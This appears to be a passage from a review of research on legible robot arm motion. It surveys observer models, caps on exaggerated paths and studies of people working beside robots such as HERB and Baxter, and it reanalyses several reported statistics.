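Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, began by asking how people signal a goal to each other. Fourteen people reached for one of two bottles standing five centimetres apart, once while the experimenter ignored them and once while he watched and they tried to make their target as clear as possible through motion alone. When trying to communicate, they took longer (750 milliseconds against 650) and opened their hand to its widest earlier, 59% of the way through the movement instead of 71%. Many also changed their grip, for example taking the bottle from the top. They hardly exaggerated the path at all, although deviations smaller than about 15 centimetres would not have shown on the video. In the pilot, two people who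 already knew the research had produced reaches very like Dragan and Srinivasa's.

The team then put these four cues, alone and in every combination, into videos of a simulated robot arm. Thirty people each watched 96 videos, stopping each one when they were sure of the target. Their score was the fraction of the video played by then, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so a lower score is better.

| Cues in the robot's motion | Average score |
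|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.63 |
| Changed grip | 0.52 |
| Longer duration | 0.50 |
| Exaggerated path and changed grip | 0.49 |
| Longer duration and changed grip | 0.46 |
| All four cues | 0.44 |

Exaggeration made people's guesses worse, both on its own and in every combination that left out the changed grip. Kebüde and colleagues suggest this may be because viewers watched a flat screen from a single position, with poor depth perception, and because the arm always exaggerated in the same direction, horizontally away from the other object. The exaggerated paths were also made by hand from points in one participant's reach. As with Baxter's curve, then, the experiment shows that exaggeration can make guesses worse, but it doesn't show that a path computed for that camera would have done so. The apparent benefit of a longer duration may also be partly due to reaction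 time, because a viewer who takes half a second to press the key loses a smaller fraction of a longer video.

Kebüde and colleagues also summarize a 2016 study by Bodden and colleagues, which compared Dragan's kinds of motion with Zhao's. It found no single best solution. Simple and straight reaches could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

### Ten legibility measures on the same paths

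Most of these studies compare a few paths, often ones that a particular method favours. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, point out that comparing ten methods in pairs would take 45 experiments, and that each experiment would usually judge a method by one movement between two points. Instead, they made a set of paths by hand, measured how often people guessed the goal of each, and then checked whether each method's scoring formula ranked the paths in the same order. The human data don't depend on any method, so anyone with a new formula can reuse them.

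For the first set, the team filmed a Franka Emika arm reaching for one of three objects along eight different paths, including one designed to be confusing. They cut each video at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way, which gave 32 clips. Each of 640 people, about 80 per path, watched the four clips of one path in order and guessed the target after each one.

Wallkotter and colleagues tested ten formulas from six papers. They used a rank correlation to measure agreement, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Most formulas scored around 0.5, and Dragan and Srinivasa's did about as well as the rest. Busch and colleagues' formula had the strongest correlation, but it uses people's guesses as an input, so a high score was almost guaranteed. Among the others, the team recommends a formula by Bodden and colleagues based on the angle between the hand's direction of movement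 and the goal. They conclude that none of the formulas captures everything that makes a motion clear to people, but they didn't tune any of them to the scene, which might have improved some of the results.

A correlation of 0.5 may even overstate how well some of the formulas predict people's guesses. People generally guessed better the more of the path they had seen, so a formula that only measured how much of the path was in the clip would also have correlated with their guesses to some extent. The team noticed the reverse problem in several formulas from reinforcement learning, which deduct points for length. These correlated negatively with people's guesses because the longer clips were easier.

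The second set tested viewing angle. The team simulated an arm reaching for one of four cubes along two different paths, stopped each video halfway, and showed it from three angles to 102 people. The angle changed how often people guessed correctly. Eight of the ten formulas don't account for angle, so at best they could predict which of the two paths was clearer. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula scored the straighter path higher, but people guessed better with the other one. A single pair of paths is weak evidence against a formula, but the effect of angle is a more general problem, because it means that a path's legibility depends on where it is seen from.

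This design also leaves out the planner. It tests how well a formula ranks paths that someone else made, but a formula could rank them fairly well and still lead a planner to a strange path that nobody thought to include.

### Planning for the observer's viewpoint

The original model assumes an observer who knows exactly where the robot's hand is in space. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, replace this observer with one who sees a flat image from a particular place. If T turns a path in space into the path as it appears in that image, the new cost is

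C_view(path) = C(T(path))

The planner projects the candidate goals into the image as well, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. From the side, a swing to the right is mostly a change in depth and is hard to see. But from slightly above, the farther bottle appears higher in the image, so the planner exaggerates the motion upwards instead. This path is no less efficient for the robot than the old one. It is clearer from the side but less clear to an observer who can see the hand's true position.

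The team extended the model to cases where something hides the robot for part of its path. While the hand is out of sight, the modelled observer considers all the places it could have reached in the time that has passed. The hand's hidden motion can't affect what the observer believes, so the planner moves it straight through the hidden stretch and exaggerates its motion only where the observer can see it.

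Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the hidden-path version on 94 people, using a dot that moved behind a barrier with a small window. The new planner sent the dot past the window, while the old one exaggerated its motion to the right and missed the window. People who watched the new path guessed the goal earlier and more confidently, and nearly all of the difference arose while the dot was at the window. Once the dot came out from behind the barrier, its path there no longer affected people's guesses, as the model predicts.

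In a test of the side view with 196 people, the path planned for that view was again significantly more legible. But people's scores for both paths fell towards the end, when the dot started moving down to its goal. Several people wrote that the dot seemed to be changing goals. They had taken its upward movement to mean it was going further away, so it seemed to be coming back when it moved down.

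The largest gain came with a simulated seven-jointed arm, seen from the side or at an angle. People identified the goal 44% of the time when the planner accounted for their viewpoint and 20% of the time when it didn't. The arm was still hard to read, though. If people were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations, 44% is below the 50% expected from guessing. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that from some viewpoints no change in the arm's path may be enough, and suggest moving the head and torso as well.

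The method also needs to know where the observer is, and it treats them as a camera, but a real person in the room has other cues to depth. People also see only what is in front of them. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni address this limitation for mobile robots with a planner that tries to keep a robot waiter's legible movements within a particular customer's field of view.

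### Learning the observer model from people's guesses

Correcting the viewpoint still leaves the engineer to write down C. The team behind the comparison of ten formulas proposed learning the observer model from data instead. In the method of Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, a neural network called V looks at one point of the path at a time and rates how strongly it suggests a given goal. The ratings add up along the path, and the totals become probabilities:

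score(G) = sum of V(position − G) over all points of the path

P(G | path) = exp(score(G)) / (sum of exp(score) over all candidate goals)

V here is a learned rating, not the cost-to-go. To train the network, the engineer shows people a path, counts how many choose each object, and adjusts V until the probabilities match those proportions. The network takes as input only the hand's position relative to one goal at a time, so it can handle new arrangements and numbers of objects without retraining. But the version tested would not account for the direction the hand points, which made such a difference with Baxter.

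Despite the method's purpose, the team trained it on labels from formulas rather than on human guesses. They generated 100,000 simulated paths and labelled them with four existing formulas, including Dragan and Srinivasa's and the viewpoint-based one. On new paths, SLOT-V reproduced the labels with an average accuracy between 87.5% and 100%, depending on the formula and the test. T-REX, a rival learning method, reached between 75% and 88%. The experiment shows that the network is flexible enough to imitate the hand-written models. The team leaves for future work whether it can predict people better than those models do.

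The main obstacle is the amount of data. SLOT-V needed about 10,000 labelled paths to reach 80% accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many for people to label by hand. In the earlier comparison, 640 people labelled 32 clips, with about 80 guesses for each. At that rate, 10,000 paths would need about 800,000 guesses. The team thinks 10,000 may be an overestimate, because in normal training the network can go over the same examples several times. They also suggest choosing the paths more cleverly to reduce the number further.

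## How much exaggeration is too much?

In the two-bottle example, moving the hand out to the right made the right-hand bottle look like a more likely target. In Dragan and Srinivasa's observer model, moving the hand further out always makes that bottle look more likely still. A planner that relies on the model alone can therefore send the hand far past the bottle, where a person watching would probably think the robot had broken down.

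### Why the planner doesn't stop on its own

Once their planner could generate legible paths automatically, Dragan and Srinivasa found that it could keep exaggerating them indefinitely. Their 2013 paper proves this for two goals and the squared-speed cost. The planner's push away from the wrong goal weakens as the modelled observer grows more certain, but it never reaches zero at a finite distance. Each round of gradient ascent therefore bends the path a little further, and the path's cost can grow without limit.

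This happens because the model compares the candidate goals only with each other. It weights each goal by exp(−detour), and the motion so far adds the same amount to every detour, so it cancels out. Wasted motion therefore can't make both bottles less likely at once.

Suppose the hand moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (10, 5), with the bottles still at (3, 10) and (−3, 10). It has travelled 11.18 units, more than the direct path to either bottle (10.44), and is still 8.60 units from the right-hand bottle. Reaching that bottle this way means an absurd detour of 9.34 units, but reaching the left-hand bottle would mean a detour of 14.67. The right-hand bottle is therefore about 200 times as likely as the left under the model, which gives it a probability of over 99%.

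The model can't represent an observer who thinks that neither bottle explains the motion, because the two bottles' probabilities must add up to one. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) makes the same point about plans made of separate actions. If the observer is certain that the robot has one of a few known goals, a very inefficient plan can still score high for legibility, as long as it would be even less likely under the other goals.

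### Adding "something else"

A simple extension of the example shows what changes when the observer can doubt both bottles. It is an illustration, not a published model. Besides the two bottles, the observer considers a third hypothesis, "something else", which covers a fault, a goal nobody thought of and anything similar. Its weight is always 0.1, while a perfectly efficient motion towards a bottle gives that bottle a weight of 1:

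P(right bottle | path so far) = exp(−detour for right) / (exp(−detour for right) + exp(−detour for left) + 0.1)

The cost already spent no longer cancels, because it lowers the weights of both bottles and leaves the 0.1 unchanged.

| Motion so far | Right bottle, two-goal model | Right bottle, extended model | "Something else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, at (0.75, 2.5) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
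| Direct path, at (1.5, 5) | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Exaggerated path, at (2.5, 2.5) | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Exaggerated path, at (4, 5) | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Straight to (5, 2.5) | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Straight to (10, 5) | over 0.99 | under 0.001 | over 0.99 |

The move to (10, 5) now convinces the modelled observer that the robot is doing something else. The moderate exaggeration from the earlier example still helps a quarter of the way up, where it raises the probability of the right bottle from 0.60 to 0.74. By halfway it no longer helps, and at three quarters the direct path does better, giving the right bottle a probability of 0.88 compared with 0.76 for the exaggerated path. On the rough legibility score used earlier, the gain from exaggerating falls from 0.10 to 0.03.

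The result for moderate exaggeration depends heavily on the weight chosen for "something else". With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the exaggerated path would lead at halfway by 0.94 to 0.81, but the move to (10, 5) would still leave the right bottle below 1%. The extension is also obviously wrong at the end of the exaggerated path, where it still gives "something else" a probability of 0.23 even though the hand is on the bottle and a person would have stopped wondering.

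### Capping the cost

Dragan and Srinivasa keep the two-goal model and limit where the planner may use it. Their trust region is a cap on the cost of the whole path:

C(path) ≤ β

As long as the path's cost is below β, the planner improves the path as before. When a step would push the cost above β, the planner drops the part of the step that adds cost and keeps the part that makes the path more legible at the same cost. If the cost still ends up above β, a small correction brings it back to β. This has the same effect as subtracting a penalty, λC, from the legibility score and adjusting λ to keep the cost within β.

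In the bottle example, the moderately exaggerated path costs 11.55 and a path through (10, 5) costs 19.78, so a cap of 12 would allow only the first. With two goals and the squared-speed cost, more exaggeration always raises the score, so the planner will bend the path as far as the cap β allows, in the direction determined by the observer model.

Dragan explains in her thesis that capping the cost of a whole path also limits how probable "something else" can become at any moment along it. The whole path must cost at least as much as the motion so far plus the lowest-cost way to finish, so the cap limits the detour that raises this probability. To keep the probability below 20% in the extended example, the detour for the right bottle must stay under 0.92, which means a cap of about 11.36. The moderate path would just exceed that cap. If "something else" had a weight of 0.01, the cap could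 rise to about 13.66. Someone therefore has to estimate how ready people are to doubt the robot, whether as a weight or as β.

### Testing the cap on people

To find out where exaggeration stops helping, Dragan and Srinivasa made videos of a dot moving to one of two goals along seven different paths. One was the predictable path, and their planner produced the other six with β set to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people online and got usable answers from 297. Each person watched one video and stopped it when they felt confident they knew the goal. The videos lasted 28 seconds so that differences in reaction time would matter little. The team scored the answers as in its earlier experiment.

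The choice of path accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, compared with 2% in the earlier experiment. Every path with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one. The average score was highest at a cap of β = 40, and raising the cap further brought no gain.

The team had expected legibility to fall again at some large β, but it didn't fall significantly even at 320. The distribution of scores showed that with a very large cap, people either guessed near the beginning or waited until the end, and few stopped the video in between. This may explain the result, because someone who guesses correctly in the first few seconds gets a high score without having to interpret the strange middle of the path. A person working beside a robot can't stop the motion at that point, and may change their mind when the hand keeps going outwards.

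Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people, using the predictable path and the paths for 40 and 320. This time everyone saw the first half of the motion, guessed the goal, and rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were. They also rated how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither goal. Confidence, with confident wrong guesses counted against it, was higher for the 40 path than for the predictable path or the 320 path. People who saw the 320 path believed significantly more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal than those who saw the 40 path (t(57) = 5.7, p < 0.001).

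The evidence on confidence is weaker, and the paper misreports it. Dragan and Srinivasa call the advantage of β = 40 significant, but they print t(57) = 2.43 with p = 0.45. The same value appears in the 2013 conference paper, the 2014 article and Dragan's thesis, so they didn't introduce the error when they revised the work. A t of 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.02, or about 0.045 after the Tukey correction for multiple comparisons that they used in the main experiment. The printed figure is therefore probably 0.045 with a zero missing, which would make the result only just significant.

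The abstract of the 2013 paper claims that outside the trust region the path becomes confusing and people's confidence drops significantly. The ratings for "neither goal" are the best support for this claim. They also capture doubt that the main measure missed, since a person who has to choose between two goals can pick the right one while suspecting that the dot is going to neither.

### Choosing β for a real robot

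The value of 40 applies only to that experiment. It is in units of squared speed, so it would change with the size of the scene or the duration of the movement. Each cap tested was also double the previous one, and scores barely changed above 20, so the experiment doesn't locate the best value precisely.

A dot on a screen is also an unusually easy case, because people agreed that it should move in a straight line. They disagreed about how HERB should move. β limits a path's cost under C, the robot's estimate of what people expect. If that estimate is wrong, a path well within the limit may look bizarre to one person and ordinary to another. What looks odd may also depend on who is moving, and Dragan and Srinivasa suggest a smaller β for human motion.

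They propose two ways to choose β in practice. The robot could learn it from the person it works with, or set it based on how ambiguous the scene is, which it can measure by the legibility score of the predictable path. In the bottle example, the direct path scores roughly 0.65. When the bottles are half as far apart, the score drops to 0.56, so the robot could exaggerate more.

Setting β by ambiguity, however, may require more exaggeration than people will accept. In the extended example, a large detour makes the observer doubt the robot even when the bottles are close together and the robot has a good reason for it. In some scenes, then, no path will be both clear enough and ordinary enough. For ambiguity that motion can't resolve, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that the robot explicitly yield or ask for clarification.

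Learning β from each person avoids this problem, but the right value may change as the person gets used to the robot. Dragan's thesis describes a follow-up in which 16 people first watched HERB reach directly for an object in a different position. About 70% of them then chose the direct reach as closer to what they expected, whereas people in the original experiment had found the exaggerated reach at least as close. Dragan reports this result as significant, although 11 out of 16 would not normally be enough for significance. If expectations do shift, C changes, and the β learned earlier may no longer be right.

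### Models that include doubt

The cap keeps the planner away from paths where the observer model is wrong, but Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that it doesn't correct the model. The robot still can't calculate what a confused person would think, so it can't tell whether a person has already begun to doubt it, or which movement would restore their confidence.

The closest published counterpart to the "something else" extension is in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021). The observer in that paper considers several models of the robot, each of which may specify its goals, abilities and costs. Another model, M⁰, covers the possibility that none of the others is right. M⁰ gives every possible behaviour the same small likelihood, as if the robot were acting at random, and the observer initially considers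 it less probable than the other models. When the robot does something that the other models explain badly, the observer's belief shifts towards M⁰.

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot delivering coffee in an office. A manager watching it thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. A route that is efficient for both errands doesn't confuse the manager, but it doesn't reveal the errand either. A route that is efficient only for coffee is both unsurprising and legible. The robot could also take a route that rules out mail completely but is a poor way to deliver coffee. Under earlier definitions, that route might count as the most legible, because coffee is the only possible goal left. If M⁰ is included, the manager may instead conclude that the robot is doing something unexpected.

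This makes it possible to score confusion separately from legibility. Sreedharan and colleagues call behaviour explicable if it keeps the probability of M⁰ low, whichever of the known goals the observer favours. Legible behaviour has to make the true goal probable, so any probability assigned to M⁰ lowers its score. A planner using this score can therefore limit exaggeration without a separate cap, although someone still has to choose M⁰'s initial probability.

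Many planners still lack such a hypothesis. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) presents DUBIOUS, a planner for scenes with several observers. Its definition of legibility and its observer model come from earlier work in which the observer picks whichever goal the motion reaches most efficiently. Learning the observer model from data wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Wallkötter and colleagues designed SLOT-V to replace hand-written models, but it also divides all the probability among the objects in the scene. To learn when people become confused, it would need an output for "neither" and training data in which people could give that answer.

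### Confusing and misleading exaggeration

Exaggeration can also lead observers to infer the wrong goal without making them doubt the robot. In the earlier three-bottle example, a hand that drifted to the right on its way to the middle bottle seemed to be going for the right-hand one. A robot could make the same mistake if it swung away from the left-hand bottle without accounting for the one on the right. The extended model doesn't prevent this, because the observer still favours the wrong bottle and gives "something else" a probability of less than 0.05.

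This exaggeration is misleading rather than confusing, because the observer has a plausible but wrong explanation for it. The path is only 2% longer than the direct one, so a limit on path length would do little to prevent it. A misled observer may also be harder to correct than a confused one, who has a reason to wait and see what the robot does next.

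## Does legible motion help people who work beside a robot arm?

In most of the video studies, people only had to guess the robot's goal. Someone working beside a robot also has to act on that guess while doing their own job, so an early guess is useful only if it lets them start early. Several teams have put people next to real arms to test whether legible motion makes shared work easier.

### Filling tea orders with HERB

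*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) compared functional, predictable and legible motion in a mock coffee shop. The robot HERB fetched a coloured cup while a person gathered the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins, and both put their items on a tray. The person couldn't start gathering until they knew which cup HERB was reaching for.

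Each run had four orders and four cups, two at the front of the table and two at the back. Participants knew that HERB would take the front cups first, so they had to work out its goal only on the first and third orders, when two cups were left in the row. The front cups stood far apart, while the back cups stood close together and further from the robot, so only the third order was ambiguous. The main results come from that order.

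Eighteen people took part, five of them with a technical background. They practised once with predictable motion, then did one run with each of the three kinds of motion, in an order that varied from person to person. The team told them only that it was testing three "programs". Every reach took the same time, whatever the length of its path.

Coordination time ran from the start of HERB's motion until the person named the right colour or reached for the right ingredients. On the third order, it was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 people were quicker with legible motion. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either of the others. On the first order, coordination time did not differ between legible and predictable motion, because a direct reach for one of two widely separated cups is already clear.

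Twelve of the 18 participants said they preferred the legible program. It also tended to get higher ratings than the predictable one for qualities such as fluency, but these differences weren't significant. People felt equally safe with both.

Functional motion made some people lean back, but most kept working while the arm moved. They complained mainly that they couldn't tell where it was going, and one called out "Wait for me!" as she hurried to catch up. Others thought HERB was searching for a cup or trying to trick them, although the functional planner didn't take people into account.

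### An earlier start, but not a clearly earlier finish

It is less certain that legible motion shortens total task time, measured from the start of HERB's motion until the last ingredient touched the tray. The average time was shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the difference wasn't significant (p = .27). People took slightly longer to gather the ingredients after a legible reach. In the videos, some of them guessed early which cup the robot was reaching for, then paused to look back at it to check.

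The p-value may understate the evidence that legible motion saves time. The degrees of freedom that Dragan and colleagues report (2 and 51) fit a test that treats the 54 trials as if 54 different people had done them, which ignores how consistently each person improved. Fifteen of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. If the type of motion made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Legible motion therefore probably saved most people some time, but less than their earlier guesses would have allowed.

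The person saved time, but the person and robot together may not have. HERB generally took longer over its part than the person did, so an earlier start by the person would not have made the complete order, including the cup, ready much sooner. HERB also didn't react to the person. The task was designed this way to isolate the effect of the robot's motion on the person, but in a real kitchen a robot might use the person's early start to move on to the next job.

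In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (Busch, Grizou and colleagues, 2017), a humanoid robot learned from working with thirty people, without a model of the observer. As Grizou describes the task, the robot reached for a button, and the person pressed a button of the same colour as soon as they felt confident which one it would be. The robot received a reward when the pair finished quickly and correctly. Its motion became more legible as it learned, because people could press sooner when they guessed earlier. Unlike in the tea task, the person responded with a single press, which left them little chance to change their mind.

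### Why people called the exaggerated reach the expected one

In the tea study, Dragan and colleagues also asked people how well each reach matched what they would have expected, given the cup. People tended to rate the legible reach higher, although by definition the direct, predictable reach should have matched their expectations better. Some described the legible reach as "direct" or "efficient". Some called the predictable reach inefficient, or said it had started towards the other cup, which it hadn't.

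If a motion makes the job easier, people come to believe they would have expected it, an effect the team calls rationalization.

The team tested this explanation in the online follow-up described earlier. Sixteen people, with no ingredients to gather or goal to guess, watched a practice reach and then chose the direct reach about 70% of the time. The published p-value of .0251 can't come from 16 single choices, but a one-sided test gives that value for 22 choices out of 32. Each person therefore probably chose twice. If so, the test treated the two choices as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

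The tea participants had also practised with predictable motion, so familiarity alone doesn't explain why the two groups disagreed. But besides doing different tasks, one group stood beside a robot and filled in rating scales afterwards, while the other watched videos and chose between two of them. A cleaner test would keep the real robot and the rating scales, and tell half the participants in advance which cup to expect.

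The team also reports a correlation of .91 between people's ratings of predictability and legibility. This is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes the functional motion, which people rated low on both scales. Those low ratings would produce a high correlation even if people had distinguished perfectly well between the other two motions.

If the explanation is right, asking people what they expect after a shared task is an unreliable way to learn the cost function C, because they may describe the motion that helped them rather than the motion they would have imagined beforehand. Dragan and Srinivasa's earlier video experiment avoided this problem by having people draw the path before they saw it.

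### How far the tea study generalizes

The comparison with functional motion needs the most caution. Functional paths vary, so the team generated a small set and used the one with the lowest legibility score. The result therefore shows what happens when a functional planner produces a misleading path, and a typical functional path might do less harm.

The comparison between legible and predictable motion doesn't have this problem, but it uses only one ambiguous reach per person for each motion. The cups also came in the same order in all three runs, and one participant who noticed the pattern guessed almost immediately in his last run, although the motion was functional. The study therefore supports a strong claim about one scene, in which two cups stand close together and the hand has free space on the outer side of the target, but it can't show how common such scenes are in workplaces.

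### Three people waiting for water

Legible motion is harder to achieve with more people around the table, because each person needs to know something different. In *Me and You Together* (2017), Faria, Silva and colleagues had a Baxter robot pour water for three people at once. Each person held a cup and had to work out whether the robot was coming to them, then help it if it was or move their cup slightly away if it wasn't. Thirty-three people took part in groups of three.

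The robot learned its movements from a person who followed Dragan's principles while guiding its arm by hand. The predictable movements went directly to the target cup, and the legible ones swung wide of the other cups. A third version, the hybrid, chose between the two. It took the direct path when other cups closely surrounded the target, when they stood on the side the arm was coming from, or when there was no ambiguity. It swung wide when the other cups were all on one side and the arm could approach from the free side. In preliminary tests, wide movements confused people more than direct ones when the cups were less than 50 centimetres apart.

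| Motion | Median time to see "it's coming to me" | Median time to see "it's going to someone else" | Movements that led to the wrong person being served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.63 s | 2.66 s | 6 of 33 |
| Legible | 3.00 s | 1.59 s | 1 of 33 |
| Hybrid | 1.70 s | 1.11 s | 0 of 33 |

The hybrid version was significantly faster than the other two on both time measures. It used the same two kinds of movement, so its advantage presumably came from using each where it worked. This fits the three-bottle example, where swinging away from one neighbour made the hand seem to be heading for the other.

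Faria and colleagues conclude that legible and predictable motion did not differ in how quickly people understood them. That is reasonable for the person being served, but the evidence is less clear for the other two people. Their median time is more than a second shorter with legible motion, and the paper reports Z = −1.778 with p = 0.77. That Z corresponds to a p-value of about 0.075, so the printed figure is probably missing a zero. The difference would still miss the team's threshold of 0.017, but the evidence for it is much stronger than 0.77 suggests. When the arm steers wide of your cup, you may realise that you aren't next before your neighbour realises that they are.

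The number of serving mistakes didn't differ significantly either. Mistakes affected the times, because the team recorded 8.5 seconds, the length of a full movement, for each wrongly served person. Baxter also followed its arm with its face and talked to people, so they had cues besides the arm's path.

People's preferences were less clear than their reaction times. They rated the hybrid motion as more legible than the other two, but when asked which was least confusing, 9 chose the predictable motion, 13 the legible one and 11 the hybrid.

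*Understanding Robots* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2021) proposes a model for planning movements that everyone in a group can understand. One way to do this is to average the legibility scores computed from each person's viewpoint. With three people, the robot may then accept a path that is slightly less clear to one person because it is much clearer to the other two.

### When the robot has to read the person too

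HERB and Baxter both led and people followed, but in much shared work each partner has to watch the other. Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), set up a task in which the person and the robot each made a choice that the other had to respond to. The person picked up a cup from the left or right of the table, and the robot took one from the opposite side. The robot then emptied its cup into one of two bins, and the person had to use the same bin.

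The robot either tracked a blue glove on the person's hand to guess which cup they would grasp, or waited until a cup had left the table. It then moved to the bin either predictably or legibly. Eighteen students did four rounds with each of the four combinations.

People rated the team's fluency and the robot's contribution, capability and clarity of intentions significantly higher when the robot moved legibly. They also tended to start towards a bin earlier, but the difference was not significant (p < .09), and legible motion did not significantly affect how long they then took to begin pouring. Reading the person's hand did not significantly improve any measure on its own.

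The two abilities did interact in one measure, the share of the task during which both partners were moving. It was lowest when the robot had neither ability, and highest when it moved legibly but didn't read the person's hand. Chang and colleagues noticed that many people were trying to pour at the same moment as the robot rather than finish quickly. These people seem to have adjusted their speed to match the robot's. If so, coordination time measures only part of what people want from a partner, and they may not prefer a fast response.

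The paper says that a robot with both abilities leads to better overall team performance, but the evidence is mainly which program participants preferred. Fourteen of the 18 participants thought one program was clearly better than the rest. Seven of them chose the robot with both abilities, and four chose the one with legible motion alone, so most of the preference could be for the legible motion. The team also excluded trials in which the hand tracking failed, which makes the comparison cleaner, but people using such a robot would experience those failures.

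### Showing what the robot thinks you want

In shared autonomy, the robot infers the person's goal, and the arm's movement both helps the person and shows which goal the robot has inferred. If the robot has guessed right, the person can let go of the joystick.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) computes legibility one small movement at a time, because the person may change direction at any moment and make a full path useless. For each possible movement a, the robot calculates

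legibility(a) = log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | most similar other goal)

Here P(a | goal) is the probability that a person steering towards that goal would make the movement a. The score is high if the movement is likely for the inferred goal and unlikely for every other goal. The robot multiplies the score by a weight λ, subtracts the distance that would remain to the goal, and picks the movement with the highest total. When λ = 0, the robot gives ordinary assistance.

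While the person is steering, the motion blends their command with the robot's. The person's share starts at 60% and can fall to 20% as the robot's confidence rises and it gets closer to the goal. If the person lets go, the robot takes over completely.

In the simulation study, 20 people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. The system paused halfway, and people reported whether they thought the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people said that it had understood them in 38% of trials and correctly named the inferred target in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With legible assistance, both figures rose to 96% at λ = 5 and 99% at λ = 10. People also steered less at both of these settings.

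Raising λ from 5 to 10, the strongest setting, increased the average intuitiveness rating from 6.70 to 8.35 out of 10, but left the collaboration rating at about 7. Some people found the robot too assertive at 10. When the person is holding the controls, exaggerated motion can start to feel like interference well before it becomes confusing.

Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes eight centimetres apart. Legible assistance raised the average rating for intuitiveness from 5.08 to 8.25 and for collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. It cut control effort, measured as how hard people pushed the stick on average at each moment, by 27%. But each reach took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9), so total effort per reach fell by roughly 18%.

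That may be a good trade for people who have difficulty using their hands, whom the system is meant to help. The experiments show that people steer less when they can see that the robot has correctly inferred their target, but they do not directly test what happens when the robot assigns high confidence to the wrong one. In that case, legible motion should reveal the mistake sooner, but the robot could also control up to 80% of the movement while the person tries to correct it. The paper acknowledges this gap, and also that a cluttered table would have far more than the two targets tested.

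### When the direct path is enough

Two further studies found little or no benefit from legible motion, and their tasks help explain why.

*The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (Howell, Kolb and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 40 students who had never worked with a physical robot. Twelve times, each student screwed nuts onto bolts while an arm removed blocks from the same table. The team varied the arm's speed, the legibility of its path, and how much its working area overlapped with the student's. A legible path first lined up with the column that held the target block.

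Only the overlap affected people's comfort. Legibility had no significant effect (p = .57), although with just five people in each of the eight combinations, the study could have missed a modest one. In the early rounds, legible motion seemed to make people pause more when the arm moved slowly than when it moved fast. Howell and colleagues suspect that the slow, indirect path confused people, who stopped to work out what the robot was doing. Knowing early which block the robot would take didn't help people with the nut in front of them. They needed that information only later, when they put a new block in the empty place, and by then they could see which one was gone.

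In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the robot's goal did matter to the person. Sixty people supervised an arm as it placed coloured shapes in holes, and pushed it towards the right hole when they thought it was making a mistake. The robot followed legible, predictable or deliberately unclear paths. One group of 30 had a competent robot that would have succeeded in 75% of its 64 attempts without correction, and the other had an incompetent one that would have succeeded in 25%. People believed the robot was learning from their corrections, but its attempts were planned in advance.

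The team expected legible motion to lead to earlier and more accurate corrections, but found no significant evidence of either. One reason may be that nothing forced people to decide early. With legible and predictable motion, people stepped in, on average, with only 4% to 16% of the path left, and by then even a direct path shows where the arm is going. With ten people in each of the six conditions, the study might also have missed a small effect.

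Wang and colleagues found the reverse of what they had predicted about competence. People missed 11% of the necessary corrections with the incompetent robot and 3% with the competent one. They made unnecessary corrections in 2% of the incompetent robot's successful attempts and 10% of the competent robot's. They also intervened earlier with the competent robot. The team suggests that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

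These figures are inconsistent, however. The incompetent robot would have failed 48 times out of 64. If people missed 11% of those failures, they left about 5 failures and 16 successes uncorrected, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts should have been failures, but the paper reports 4%. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives 1%, but the paper reports 7%. The figures would fit reasonably well if the labels of the two groups had been switched in this part of the analysis. The calculation would then give 4% for the competent robot and 9% for the incompetent one, compared with published figures of 4% and 7%. The switch would also make the missed and unnecessary corrections match the team's original hypotheses. This is only a conjecture from the published averages, but anyone designing a robot around the claim that people are stricter with competent machines should check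 the data first. The lack of a legibility effect on accuracy doesn't depend on the labels.

Across all conditions, people who pushed harder or longer tended to make more precise corrections, as many learning methods assume, but the relationship was weak. A robot that learns from corrections should therefore be careful about treating a forceful push as a precise one. It should be just as careful about treating a lack of correction as approval, since people left some mistakes uncorrected with either robot.

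The studies suggest that legible motion helps when the robot could be reaching for any of several things, the person's next step depends on which one it is, and waiting to find out takes extra time or effort. The third tea order and the joystick task, where waiting meant more steering, met all three conditions. The robot also needs room to exaggerate its motion without seeming to head for something else, which is why Baxter did better when it could fall back on the direct path.

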